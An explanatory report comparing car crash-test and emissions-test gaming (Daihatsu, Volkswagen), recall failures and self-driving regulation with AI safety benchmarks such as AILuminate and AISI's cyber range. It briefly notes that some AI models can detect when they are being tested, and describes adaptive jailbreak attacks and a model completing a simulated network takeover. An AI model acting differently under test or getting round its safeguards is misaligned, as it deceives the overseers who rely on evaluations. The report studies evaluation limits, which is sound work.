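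IIHS had partly encouraged this by urging makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles sooner. It found the gap about four years after the test began, by running a crash that makers didn't expect. The number of people harmed is unknown. More than 1,600 right-front passengers died in American frontal crashes in 2014, but IIHS didn't estimate how many would have lived if both sides had been equally strong.

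Passenger-side protection improved quickly once it counted towards IIHS's awards. In April 2018, FenderBender (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a new round of passenger-side tests.

### A door lining that only the test cars had

In April 2023 an internal report at Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that develops small cars, revealed that the company had altered cars for side crash tests. When a side airbag fires, it can break the plastic lining of the door and leave a sharp edge that may injure the occupant. Claims Journal (2023) reported that Daihatsu had cut a notch in the lining of the test cars to reduce this risk, but not in the cars it sold. Daihatsu (2023) listed four affected models. Two were already on sale, and most of the 88,123 cars sold were Toyota Yaris Ativs.

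Daihatsu could do this because the maker supplies the test car under type approval. A Yaris Ativ bought from a dealer would have had the ordinary lining.

Within weeks, an internal inspection at Daihatsu showed that the company had also improperly certified the hybrid Toyota Raize in a test that drives the side of the car into a pole, according to Toyota's *Notice of Wrongdoing by Daihatsu in Collision Tests*. In December, an independent panel reported 174 further irregularities in 25 categories of test, bringing the total affected to 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023).

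The oldest case dated from 1989, so some of the misconduct had gone unnoticed for 34 years. According to Osaki in *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*, the panel blamed very tight development schedules and intense pressure on employees to pass each crash test at the first attempt, so that the company would destroy fewer cars. The panel also said that managers lacked expertise, and concluded that nobody would detect cheating.

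Toyota and Daihatsu knew of no accidents caused by the cheating. When Daihatsu repeated the original side tests with the proper parts, the cars passed, and it later found that most of the other models met the standards too. Much of the cheating therefore seems to have saved time and test cars without hiding a dangerous design.

The re-testing did find one serious fault. Daihatsu had tested the airbags of several models with a different control unit from the one in production cars. In one of these models, sold as the Daihatsu Cast and the Toyota Pixis Joy, the doors might not unlock after a side impact. The Japanese transport ministry's notice, *Vehicle Safety/Pollution Recall Campaign in Japan* (MLIT, 2024), covers 322,740 of these cars, from model years 2015 to 2023, and warns that all the doors could lock on impact and delay a rescue.

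The ministry also ran its own crash tests. Three versions of a small truck failed because the battery could come loose in a rear-end collision. This fault was unrelated to the cheating, according to Daihatsu's *Regarding the publication of the verification results of standard conformity*.

### Software that detected the test

Volkswagen cheated on exhaust pollution tests, not crash tests, using software in its diesel cars. In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers while somebody drives it through a published pattern of speeds, so the wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves. The software used signs like these to detect a test, and then ran the pollution controls fully. In ordinary driving it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Buying test cars from dealers would not have exposed the cheating, because the software was in the cars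 Volkswagen sold.

This cheat came to light by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, expected diesel cars sold in America to be clean on the road, and hoped to show European regulators that this was possible. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to fit three cars with emissions-measuring equipment and drive them. Two were Volkswagens, and both far exceeded the emissions limit.

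The engineers published their results in 2014. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year before it admitted in September 2015 what the software did. The first of these cars had gone on sale in America about seven years earlier. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated that the excess pollution from the American cars alone would cause about 60 early deaths.

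Airbags and automatic brakes also depend on software that could detect a test. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested. West Virginia's engineers avoided this problem by measuring the same cars under conditions that the cars' software didn't treat as a test.

### Airbags that grew dangerous with age

An old car can perform differently in a crash from a new one, even if no one has cheated. Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that used ammonium nitrate as a propellant. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics explains that this propellant degrades over time in high humidity and fluctuating heat. It then burns too quickly and bursts its metal container, sending fragments into the car. Crash laboratories test new cars, whose propellant is still fresh, so the airbags work properly.

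NHTSA has confirmed that exploding Takata inflators killed 28 people in the United States, and at least 400 more say the inflators injured them. About 67 million airbags are under recall there. Carrier Management (2024) puts the number of recalled vehicles worldwide at more than 100 million.

When the known toll was at least 23 deaths worldwide, NHTSA said most of the fatal airbag explosions had followed minor crashes that the victims should have walked away from. In July 2017, a driver in New South Wales failed to give way and hit a Honda CR-V. The collision was minor, but a piece of metal from the airbag struck the CR-V's driver, Huy Neng Ngo, in the neck and killed him, according to the NSW Coroners Court's *Inquest into the death of Huy Neng Ngo*.

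Wounds like this are unusual in car crashes. Before investigators knew about the defect, that could mislead them, but afterwards it helped them. When a woman in Florida died after a crash in 2014, the police at first suspected that somebody had stabbed her. Even after years of publicity, NHTSA didn't confirm the 28th American death, that of a driver in Alabama in 2018, until September 2024, when Honda supplied new information.

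Recalls began in 2008 with a limited number of Hondas, but NHTSA didn't open its formal investigation until June 2014. That led to a recall of 28.8 million airbags, and in May 2016 the agency added another 35 to 40 million. The recalls took about eight years to reach most of the airbags they now cover.

### A key that switched off the airbags

General Motors sold the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy bunch of keys, a bump from the driver's knee or a jolt from the road could move the key out of the "run" position. The engine then stalled, the power steering stopped working, and the airbags would not fire.

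Crash laboratories use a cable to pull the car smoothly along a level track with the ignition on, so the airbags have power when it reaches the barrier. A car that runs off the road may bounce over rough ground before it hits a tree, and the bouncing could turn the ignition key and cut power to the airbags before the impact.

GM engineers knew by 2004 that the key could slip and stall the car, but they treated the stalling as an inconvenience. In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stiffer switch and kept the old part number, so investigators who compared older and newer cars couldn't see from the records what had changed. The procedures for carrying over a rating would not have revealed the change either, because they rely on the maker to report changes.

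In a 2007 crash report, a Wisconsin state trooper linked the switch to airbags that had failed to fire. NHTSA considered investigating that year and again in 2010, but decided against it both times. The cause came out through a lawsuit over the death of Brooke Melton, a Georgia nurse who died in her Cobalt in 2010. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer compared the switch from her car with a newer one and found they were different.

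GM began its recall in February 2014, about ten years after its engineers first saw the problem, and it eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars for the switch. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

### Doors that stayed shut

Some newer cars have electric door latches. If a crash or fire cuts the low-voltage supply, the outside handles may stop working, and people inside may have to find a manual release they have never used. Injury readings from dummies don't reveal this danger, so a car could have it and still earn a high rating.

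Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that it had found at least 15 deaths over about a decade in crashes where occupants or rescuers could not open the doors of a burning Tesla. The door handles may not have caused all of these deaths, since some of the people might have died from their injuries or the fire even if the doors had opened. Still, the report shows that a danger can exist for years before anybody counts the deaths.

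Earlier that year, NHTSA had opened an investigation into the outside handles of about 174,000 Model Y cars after owners complained that the handles stopped working and left children shut in the back seat. These complaints didn't involve crashes. Euro NCAP didn't require outside handles to work after a crash until 2026, and China will require mechanical releases on new models from 2027.

### How defects come to light

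American law requires a recall for a safety defect even if the car meets every federal standard. NHTSA therefore needs ways to find dangers it has no test for. Owners send it complaints, and it keeps a record of fatal crashes and sends investigators to examine unusual ones. A law passed in 2000 after a series of deadly tyre failures also requires makers to send it regular reports on warranty repairs, injuries and deaths.

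If NHTSA's engineers see a pattern, they open a preliminary evaluation and ask the maker for data. They may then do a fuller engineering analysis and press for a recall. In most recalls, the maker finds the defect and reports it without such pressure. NHTSA handled 1,073 recalls in 2024, covering more than 35 million vehicles and pieces of equipment, according to its *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026).

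Counting deaths isn't enough to find a defect like GM's. If the 124 deaths happened over about nine years among 2.6 million cars, there was roughly one death a year for every 190,000 cars. Around 2019, about one person a year died on American roads for every 7,600 registered vehicles. The switch would therefore have raised the death rate by only about 4%, and differences between drivers can change a model's death rate by much more.

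Investigators need to notice how people died. A metal fragment in the neck after a slow crash points to the airbag, as did the deaths in the 1990s of people sitting too close to airbags. An airbag that doesn't fire raises less suspicion, because airbags aren't supposed to fire in every crash. This may help explain why GM's defect took so long to identify even though a state trooper had described it correctly.

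Lawsuits help because a lawyer for an injured family can demand the maker's documents and pay an expert to take the car apart. NHTSA has similar powers, but it has to decide which of many possible patterns to investigate, while a family has only one crash to explain. Lawsuits are an unreliable safeguard, though, because companies often settle them and keep the evidence confidential.

### A third of recalled cars go unrepaired

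A recall doesn't protect anybody until the owner brings the car in. In US recalls that began between 2012 and 2022, makers eventually repaired an average of 65.8% of the vehicles. For vehicles up to three years old, the figure is generally around 87%. It falls as cars age because owners visit franchised dealers less often and the cars change hands.

The maker must mail a letter to each registered owner within 60 days of telling NHTSA about the recall. In older recall campaigns, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner, or have an owner who moves, in a single year. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its letters. NHTSA can order the maker to send more notices, but it can't force an owner to have a car repaired. Federal law also lets dealers sell used cars with open recalls, though not new ones.

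This was especially harmful with Takata, because the inflators became more dangerous as the cars got older and their owners became harder to reach. On 30 September 2016, a 50-year-old woman in California died when the inflator in her 2001 Honda Civic burst. Honda had first recalled the car in 2008, but nobody had repaired it, according to Automotive Fleet. By a week after her death, carmakers had replaced 11.4 million of the first 28.8 million recalled airbags, about 40%.

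An Inspector General's review found that NHTSA's staff had not been verifying recall completion rates, as Good Morning America reported. Manufacturers later raised those rates, partly by offering mobile repairs and free towing and sending people door to door. By the end of 2019, at least one manufacturer had repaired more than 90% of its highest-priority airbags, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020).

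### Testing anywhere within a range

Testers can make it harder for carmakers to design for the test. Van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, told CarExpert and other media that Euro NCAP must "step away from those single point optimisations". He wants it to set a range of speeds and configurations and then run any test within that range. Carmakers would have to design for the whole range because they wouldn't know which crash to expect.

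Euro NCAP's engineers found that small changes to a test could greatly affect systems that try to avoid crashes, such as automatic emergency braking. Adriano Palao, who manages Euro NCAP's work on these systems, said in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up* that moving the car slightly to one side, or adding a second car beside the target, had a "tremendous effect". He concluded that some makers had tuned their systems to the tests at the expense of real driving.

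In one of the new tests, a car approaches a stationary car from behind. The stationary car is a foam target with metal pieces inside that make it look like a real car to radar. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets out a grid of 56 cases, combining eight speeds, from 10 to 80 km/h, with seven sideways positions, from a full overlap to a glancing blow at either corner. The carmaker predicts the car's result in each case, from green (best) to red (worst).

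The laboratory then runs five cases that Euro NCAP has chosen at random, three from the basic part of the grid and two from an extended part with more difficult speeds or positions. A maker that fails two of the three basic tests loses all its basic points if it simply claimed its results, but keeps a third of them if it backed its predictions with simulations under Euro NCAP's rules.

Such a small sample is more likely to reveal frequent exaggeration than occasional exaggeration. If half of a maker's predictions were too optimistic, three random tests would find at least one of them about 88% of the time. If one in ten were too optimistic, the chance would be about 27%.

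Euro NCAP also repeats the basic cases with an added complication, which it calls a robustness layer and picks at random from those the maker says the car can handle. In one, the stationary car may stand at an angle of up to 20 degrees. In another, a human takes over from the robots that normally control the test car. The driver takes the accelerator eight seconds before the expected collision and the steering wheel four seconds before it, and may look at a phone to avoid reacting to the car ahead.

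People hold a steering wheel less steadily than robots do, and some emergency braking systems give way when they sense that the driver is steering. The new check can show whether the system mistakes an inattentive driver's small movements for an attempt to avoid the crash. To pass, the car must do at least as well as it would without the complication. If it fails, the laboratory runs the rest of the basic tests without the complication, and the maker loses the points for that layer. If the car fails with the same complication in two scenarios that have the same type of target, such as another car, it is marked as failing in every scenario with that type of target.

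### What the new checks leave out

So far, robustness accounts for only 0.15 of the 1.5 points in the stationary-car scenario, and for a tenth of the points across all scenarios with cars and motorcycles. A maker could therefore ignore these complications and still earn up to 90% of the points in those scenarios.

The laboratory still tests a new car with new tyres on a dry track, at between 5 and 40°C, with no rain or snow falling and visibility of more than a kilometre. Makers can earn points for systems that work in rain, fog or low sun, or with dirt on the sensors, but they supply their own evidence from real driving, and the laboratory doesn't run a test to check it. Even for a second car beside the target, one of Palao's examples, Euro NCAP normally relies on the maker's data, though it may order a test.

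Some crashes are too dangerous or difficult to stage. Euro NCAP doesn't routinely run its head-on tests, even with a foam car, because they could damage the equipment or hurt somebody. Instead, it picks some of the carmaker's claims at random, and the carmaker has to support those with simulations or results from its own track.

From 2029, Euro NCAP plans to have test drivers take cars on long journeys to assess more of their driver-assistance systems. This should reveal problems that appear in ordinary traffic but not on a test track. Van Ratingen also wants to extend range testing to crash protection, where Euro NCAP's full crashes still use fixed speeds and overlaps.

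A wider range of test conditions still covers only the kinds of variation that testers have thought to include. It could easily include the passenger's side of a car, now that IIHS has shown why that matters. But a laboratory could have found Takata's defect only by testing inflators that had spent years in a hot, humid place, and GM's only by shaking the car or knocking the key just before the crash.

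## What do regulators ask of cars that drive themselves?

In March 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco that had a joint in the middle. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that Cruise's software had estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected correct readings from the car's laser sensor.

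The software chose the wrong action, though no part of the car had broken. A crash test can't reveal that kind of fault, because the laboratory tows the car into the barrier, so the software isn't controlling it.

Governments have traditionally set standards for cars and tested drivers separately before licensing them. The maker of a self-driving car also supplies its driver, an automated driving system. This is the hardware and software that together do all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Regulators still need to know how well the car protects people in a crash, but now also how often it will cause one. Answering that means estimating how often rare failures happen, which Downer thinks tests can't do for airliners.

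The physics that helps crash testers is little use for testing self-driving cars. A structure that survives a fast crash will probably survive a slower one of the same kind, but a system that recognises ordinary buses may not recognise an articulated one. Cummings notes that a self-driving car may drive the same road quite differently in the morning and the afternoon, possibly because the angle of the sun has changed.

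### How far would the cars have to drive?

The most direct test is to let the cars drive in real traffic and count what goes wrong. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculates how much driving this would take. It starts from the death rate for human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

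Suppose that a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true death rate is λ per mile, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, testers need a clean record so long that a fleet with that rate would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

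Statisticians call this the rule of three. To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, divide three by the rate and observe that many miles, hours or attempts without a failure. The same rule gives the three billion hours that an airliner's system would need. For cars, it gives very different distances for different kinds of harm:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
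|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could show that rates of injuries and crashes were acceptable, but not that the rate of deaths was. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 without a fatal crash. Human drivers would have caused about 0.014 deaths on average over that distance, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of the cars' safety.

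The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would usually fail the test, with only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. To estimate a death rate close to that of human drivers with a margin of 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

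The rule also assumes that the risk per mile is constant and that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will later drive. A maker could quickly collect miles without incident on quiet, straight roads in good weather, but they would show little about how safely the cars drive in a city centre in the rain. The rule also assumes that the cars don't change during the test.

### The record of one driverless fleet

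Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has published the most detailed record of a driverless fleet. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, analysed 56.7 million miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes per mile in which somebody was thought to be seriously injured. Waymo later reported a similar reduction over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

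This is strong evidence about injuries on city streets but much weaker evidence about deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would have caused only about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles. The comparison also leaves out motorways, where speeds are higher. Waymo chose where its cars drove and did its own analysis, although outsiders can check some of that analysis against the crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked to continue collecting these reports for three more years, but with lighter requirements for the companies.

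The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. According to figures cited by Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. A car can therefore be safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober, attentive one. If careful drivers had half the average death rate, it would take 550 million miles without a death to show that a car was at least as safe as they are.

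### What happens to the miles when the software changes?

Waymo's miles come from several versions of its software. Makers have to keep changing their software because new kinds of vehicles appear on the roads and crashes reveal mistakes. Cruise, for example, corrected its software after the bus crash. But an update that corrects one mistake may introduce another, and miles driven before the update can't show whether it did.

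Suppose a fleet drives five million miles a week and its maker updates the software every two months. If only the miles since the last update count, the fleet never has more than about 43 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would rule out only death rates of about six times the human rate or higher.

An update may leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so discarding all the earlier miles is too strict, but counting all of them is too generous. A maker can look for differences by replaying recorded traffic to the new version in simulation. This gives it an argument for keeping some of the old evidence, though the argument depends on how accurate the simulation is. Crash testers have a similar problem when a car's design changes, but they can weigh the new car and measure its wheelbase. Nobody has an equally simple way to measure whether a change to a driving system is small.

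Under UN Regulation No. 156, a carmaker must check whether a software update could affect safety or any system that an authority has approved before sending it out. If the update would affect an approval, the maker has to go back to the authority first. The regulation took effect in 2021 and covers ordinary cars as well as self-driving ones. The maker must know which software each car has. It must also have a system for managing updates, and an approval authority assesses that system and certifies it for up to three years. If an update sent over the air fails, the car must return to the earlier version or go into a safe state.

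Regulation No. 156 doesn't require the maker to repeat every test after every update. It relies on the maker to recognise the important changes, as NHTSA relies on makers when it carries over a crash rating. American law requires no comparable approval, so a maker can send an update without asking NHTSA, though it must report a recall if the update corrects a safety defect.

### What the United Nations added to track tests

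On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that writes many of the world's vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One regulation is for countries that use type approval. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States. At the same time, the forum amended about 90 older regulations so they would still apply to cars without driver controls.

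The first text will become UN Regulation No. 185, but it is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the new rules to take effect in roughly a month. However, a United Nations notice (2026) records that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and governments have six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before late January 2027. The global technical regulation doesn't bind carmakers until a country writes it into its own law.

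The rules for automated driving systems (ADS) rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on the strict test methods and pass/fail criteria of a conventional regulation, according to the Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The requirements for driving are broad. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".

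The maker first defines where and when the system may drive, which engineers call its operational design domain. This covers the area, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft. The maker then has to consider the scenarios the car could meet there, such as a cyclist swerving round a parked van.

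Testing takes place in simulation, on a track and on real roads, because each method makes up for weaknesses in the others. Engineers can simulate thousands of versions of a scenario in which a cyclist swerves, but the results are useless if the simulated cyclist doesn't move like a real one. A track test uses the real car, but engineers have time for only a few versions. Real roads have real cyclists, but dangerous moments are rare and nobody can safely arrange them. Makers must therefore show that their simulations are credible, and authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

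Someone still has to list what the car might encounter. In May 2026 Sentient Futures, an organisation taking part in the talks, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users". GlobalAutoRegs reports that the draft already described the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and they put off the decision until a later meeting.

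The rules also require the maker to run a safety management system for the whole life of the product, from development to use on the road, with regular independent audits. Auditors look at how the company finds hazards, who can stop a release and what happens after a crash. Good management doesn't prove that a car is safe, but a company without it may not notice when an update makes the car worse.

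Once the cars are on sale, the maker has to monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each car carries a recorder so investigators can find out what the system was doing. Kalra and Paddock showed that nobody can measure the death rate before the cars go on sale, so monitoring matters more here than it does for crash protection.

### What goes into a safety case

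The new UN texts require a safety case. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists "a valid Safety Case" among the draft's requirements, and the adopted version is reportedly built around one. A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence intended to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a self-driving car, it has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

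Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city at up to 45 mph. Its main claim is that they pose no unreasonable risk there. To support this, it might claim that the taxis stop in time for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. The evidence could be 200 track tests and 50,000 simulated ones. In its argument, the company has to explain why these tests represent how people in that city step into the road, why the simulator is accurate enough, and what danger remains.

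The authority can challenge any of these steps. It might find that every track test used an adult-sized dummy. But a reviewer can overlook the same things as the maker. A safety case for Cruise's taxi might have included many tests with buses but none with articulated buses, and the gap would have gone unnoticed unless somebody had asked about them.

The authority also has to decide how safe a system must be. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. There is no agreed death rate for such a driver. Proposed guidance treats the competent driver as a general concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The maker explains how it has applied the concept, and no single method counts as the best. Two authorities could therefore reach different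 decisions about the same car, whereas a numerical limit such as a HIC of 700 would leave them much less room to disagree.

The European Union had already moved in this direction in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. They include performance requirements and tests, but the European Union considered the systems so complex that makers should also supply documents showing that they are free of unreasonable risks. This is a return to design analysis, which crash testers mostly don't need.

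### American standards written for a human driver

American regulators first ran into a simpler problem because some of their tests needed a steering wheel. To test electronic stability control under Standard No. 126, for example, NHTSA uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern to make the car swerve. When Google asked about cars without manual controls, NHTSA replied in 2016 that a maker couldn't certify a car to a standard unless the agency had a way to verify that it complied. A car without a steering wheel would have needed an exemption, even if an otherwise identical car with one would have passed.

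NHTSA (2020) withdrew this part of its answer. It said a maker could certify a car with reasonable care even if NHTSA couldn't run its own test on it. As with other cars, the maker could rely on a simulation or steer the car some other way during the test. This didn't help where a standard requires the equipment itself. Standard No. 135, for example, requires a foot control for the brakes, so a maker still needed an exemption or a new rule to leave out the brake pedal.

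NHTSA also explained how it would check a car that it couldn't fully test. It could run the parts of the test that still worked, repeat the maker's own test, or ask for the maker's evidence and have its engineers judge it. It could still seek a recall if the car didn't comply, but it might have to examine the maker's reasoning, much as a European authority reviews a safety case, instead of relying on its own measurement.

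NHTSA has since been changing the standards themselves. In 2022 it adapted its occupant protection requirements to cars without manual controls. In *Technical Translation Research* (2025), it asked for comments on a study of how 81 federal standards apply to unusual designs, including self-driving cars. In 2026 it proposed to stop requiring a gear display in self-driving cars that have no steering wheel or gear lever, according to PolicyRisk's *Uncle Sam Seeks Input on UN Rules for Robot Cars* (2026).

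These changes make it easier to sell a car without a steering wheel, but they add no test of how well the car drives. The federal standards never covered driving skill, because the states license drivers. Sidley noted in March 2026 that the US still had no federal regulation of automated driving systems comparable to the EU's. NHTSA can seek a recall when a driving system has a safety defect, but only after the defect has appeared, usually on the road.

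Sidley also thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules, although American officials supported it. Federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and a requirement to make a convincing argument seems unlikely to meet that condition.

### Would a driving test be enough?

Some people would judge a self-driving car by its results alone, as a crash test does. A driving examiner tests how a learner drives without studying the learner's brain, and a regulator could likewise give every car the same test without studying its software. All makers would face the same requirement, a new company with an unusual design could pass as easily as an old one, and officials wouldn't have to decide whether a thousand-page safety case was persuasive. Cummings complains that American transport departments have too few people who understand the technology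 deeply, a shortage that would hinder reviews of safety cases more than a driving test.

A short driving test works for people partly because examiners already know a lot about them. Someone who parks well and gives way at junctions can almost certainly recognise an articulated bus as a bus, so the examiner doesn't need to check. A self-driving car could pass the same test and still fail to recognise one. In testimony to Congress, RAND said that a road test like the one for a driving licence could show that a car has basic driving skills, but couldn't assess its safety performance.

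Others want to rely on results from the road. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a medical treatment. Doctors sometimes end a trial early when the treatment works so well that withholding it from the other patients would be unethical, and he thinks the cars' record now justifies a rapid expansion. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* adds that cars in wide use would travel more miles, learn faster and become safer sooner.

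Schneier contrasts this with the view of someone who co-wrote *Driving Intelligence*, a book about self-driving cars. The writer objects to excusing deaths by saying that human drivers would have killed people anyway, since a drug company couldn't defend deaths in a cancer trial by pointing out that cancer kills people. But drug trials do compare deaths among treated and untreated patients, and a treatment can succeed even though some patients die, which weakens the comparison. One important difference is that patients agree to take part in a trial, whereas a pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless taxi has not agreed to take part in anything.

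Cummings calls testing, mostly in the real world, the key to reducing software errors. But she argues that nobody can predict all the ways self-driving systems fail, so regulators should decide where the cars may operate and issue permits accordingly.

Much of the disagreement depends on when the regulator has to decide. Before a car goes into service, there can be no useful record of deaths, so the regulator needs some other reason to allow it on the road. After a hundred million miles, a good record is stronger evidence than most arguments. To build that record, a regulator can allow a small fleet in a limited area and let it grow as the miles accumulate. If the cars were twice as deadly as human drivers, they would cause about 0.2 deaths on average in the first ten million miles, and the regulator would probably see the problem in the number of injuries before many people had died.

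## Do AI safety tests predict behaviour in use?

Testing driving on real roads is dangerous, but testing a chatbot is easy and hurts nobody. The tester types a request, reads the reply and decides whether it is harmful, and can send the next request a second later.

In some ways this makes AI models better suited to outcome tests than cars are. Testers don't need to know how a model was built, so they can use the same test even if its architecture is unusual. This matters more for AI than for cars because design analysis is less useful for AI. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes today's AI systems as black boxes that people have to judge by experiment.

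Testers can also repeat the whole test for every release. An AI test takes computing time but, unlike a crash test, does not damage the product, so testers have less need for carry-over ratings.

The tester can also examine the same model that people will use. A crash laboratory has to assume that other cars from the same factory resemble the one it destroyed, whereas a trained model is a file of numbers and every copy is identical. A developer could still submit a different file from the one it sells, much as Daihatsu fitted special door linings to its test cars, but anyone with both files could compare them exactly.

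None of this shows that the results predict what the model will do in use. For cars, researchers checked that against accident records.

### Twelve thousand hidden requests

AILuminate is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that resembles a consumer crash-test rating. MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. The benchmark gives each chatbot one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, for how well it resists requests for harmful material. The requests fall into 12 categories, including violent crime, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice.

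For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 practice requests for developers and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test, with 1,000 per category in each set. Some are written as if by a malicious or vulnerable person asking directly, and others as if by someone who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

A group of AI models then judges whether each reply breaks the benchmark's rules, and people check a small sample of the judgments. A chatbot's score is the percentage of its replies that break the rules. Every grade except the top one depends on how this score compares with a reference score. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring publicly downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and uses the worse of their scores as the reference.

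Suppose the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its replies, or 240 out of 12,000. The grades would then be:

| Grade | Rule for the grade | Harmful replies out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of all replies | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference score | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference score | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference score | 360 to 719 |
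| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score | 720 or more |

Under a relative grade, a chatbot that never changes can slip from Good to Fair as small models improve, so developers have to keep improving theirs to hold their grade. But this also means that Good doesn't correspond to any particular level of danger. In crash testing, a head injury criterion of 700 represents roughly the same blow every year.

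The AI judges are a large source of error. MLCommons tuned them to seldom pass harmful replies, so they often mark harmless ones as harmful. The same bias affects the reference system's scores, so much of it cancels out in the comparison. Even so, Ghosh and colleagues warn that a chatbot's margin of error can span more than one grade.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems in English, mostly from 2024. Four are rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The two Fair systems are models from the French company Mistral. Both were also graded with a filter that checks their output, which raised them to Good. A model's grade alone therefore doesn't show how safe the finished product is. For this reason, MLCommons requires a product advertised with a grade to have the same filters and standing instructions as the one it tested.

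MLCommons also tries to stop developers from designing for the test, the way carmakers did when they strengthened only the driver's side. It keeps the official requests and the details of its judges secret, and holds other requests in reserve. It also bars developers from simply teaching their models to refuse the listed topics, and can permanently ban those that break the rules.

The benchmark covers only one request and one reply at a time, and contractors wrote the requests. It leaves out expert attackers, who adapt their wording to the replies they get. PRISM Eval, a company that worked with MLCommons, built a program that adapts its wording automatically. In a preliminary study, the program's success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that several leading models earned Good or Very Good on AILuminate in standard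 use, but that every model tested did worse against requests designed to defeat its safeguards. A good grade is therefore mainly evidence of how a model responds to people who don't try hard to get around its safeguards.

### A network to break into

Other tests measure what a model can do when told to cause harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network on which a model has to carry out a 32-step cyberattack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

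According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. That difference is weak evidence, because with only ten attempts each, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change its estimates, even without a new product release. Testers can therefore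 examine the exact model on sale only if they test again whenever the developer updates it.

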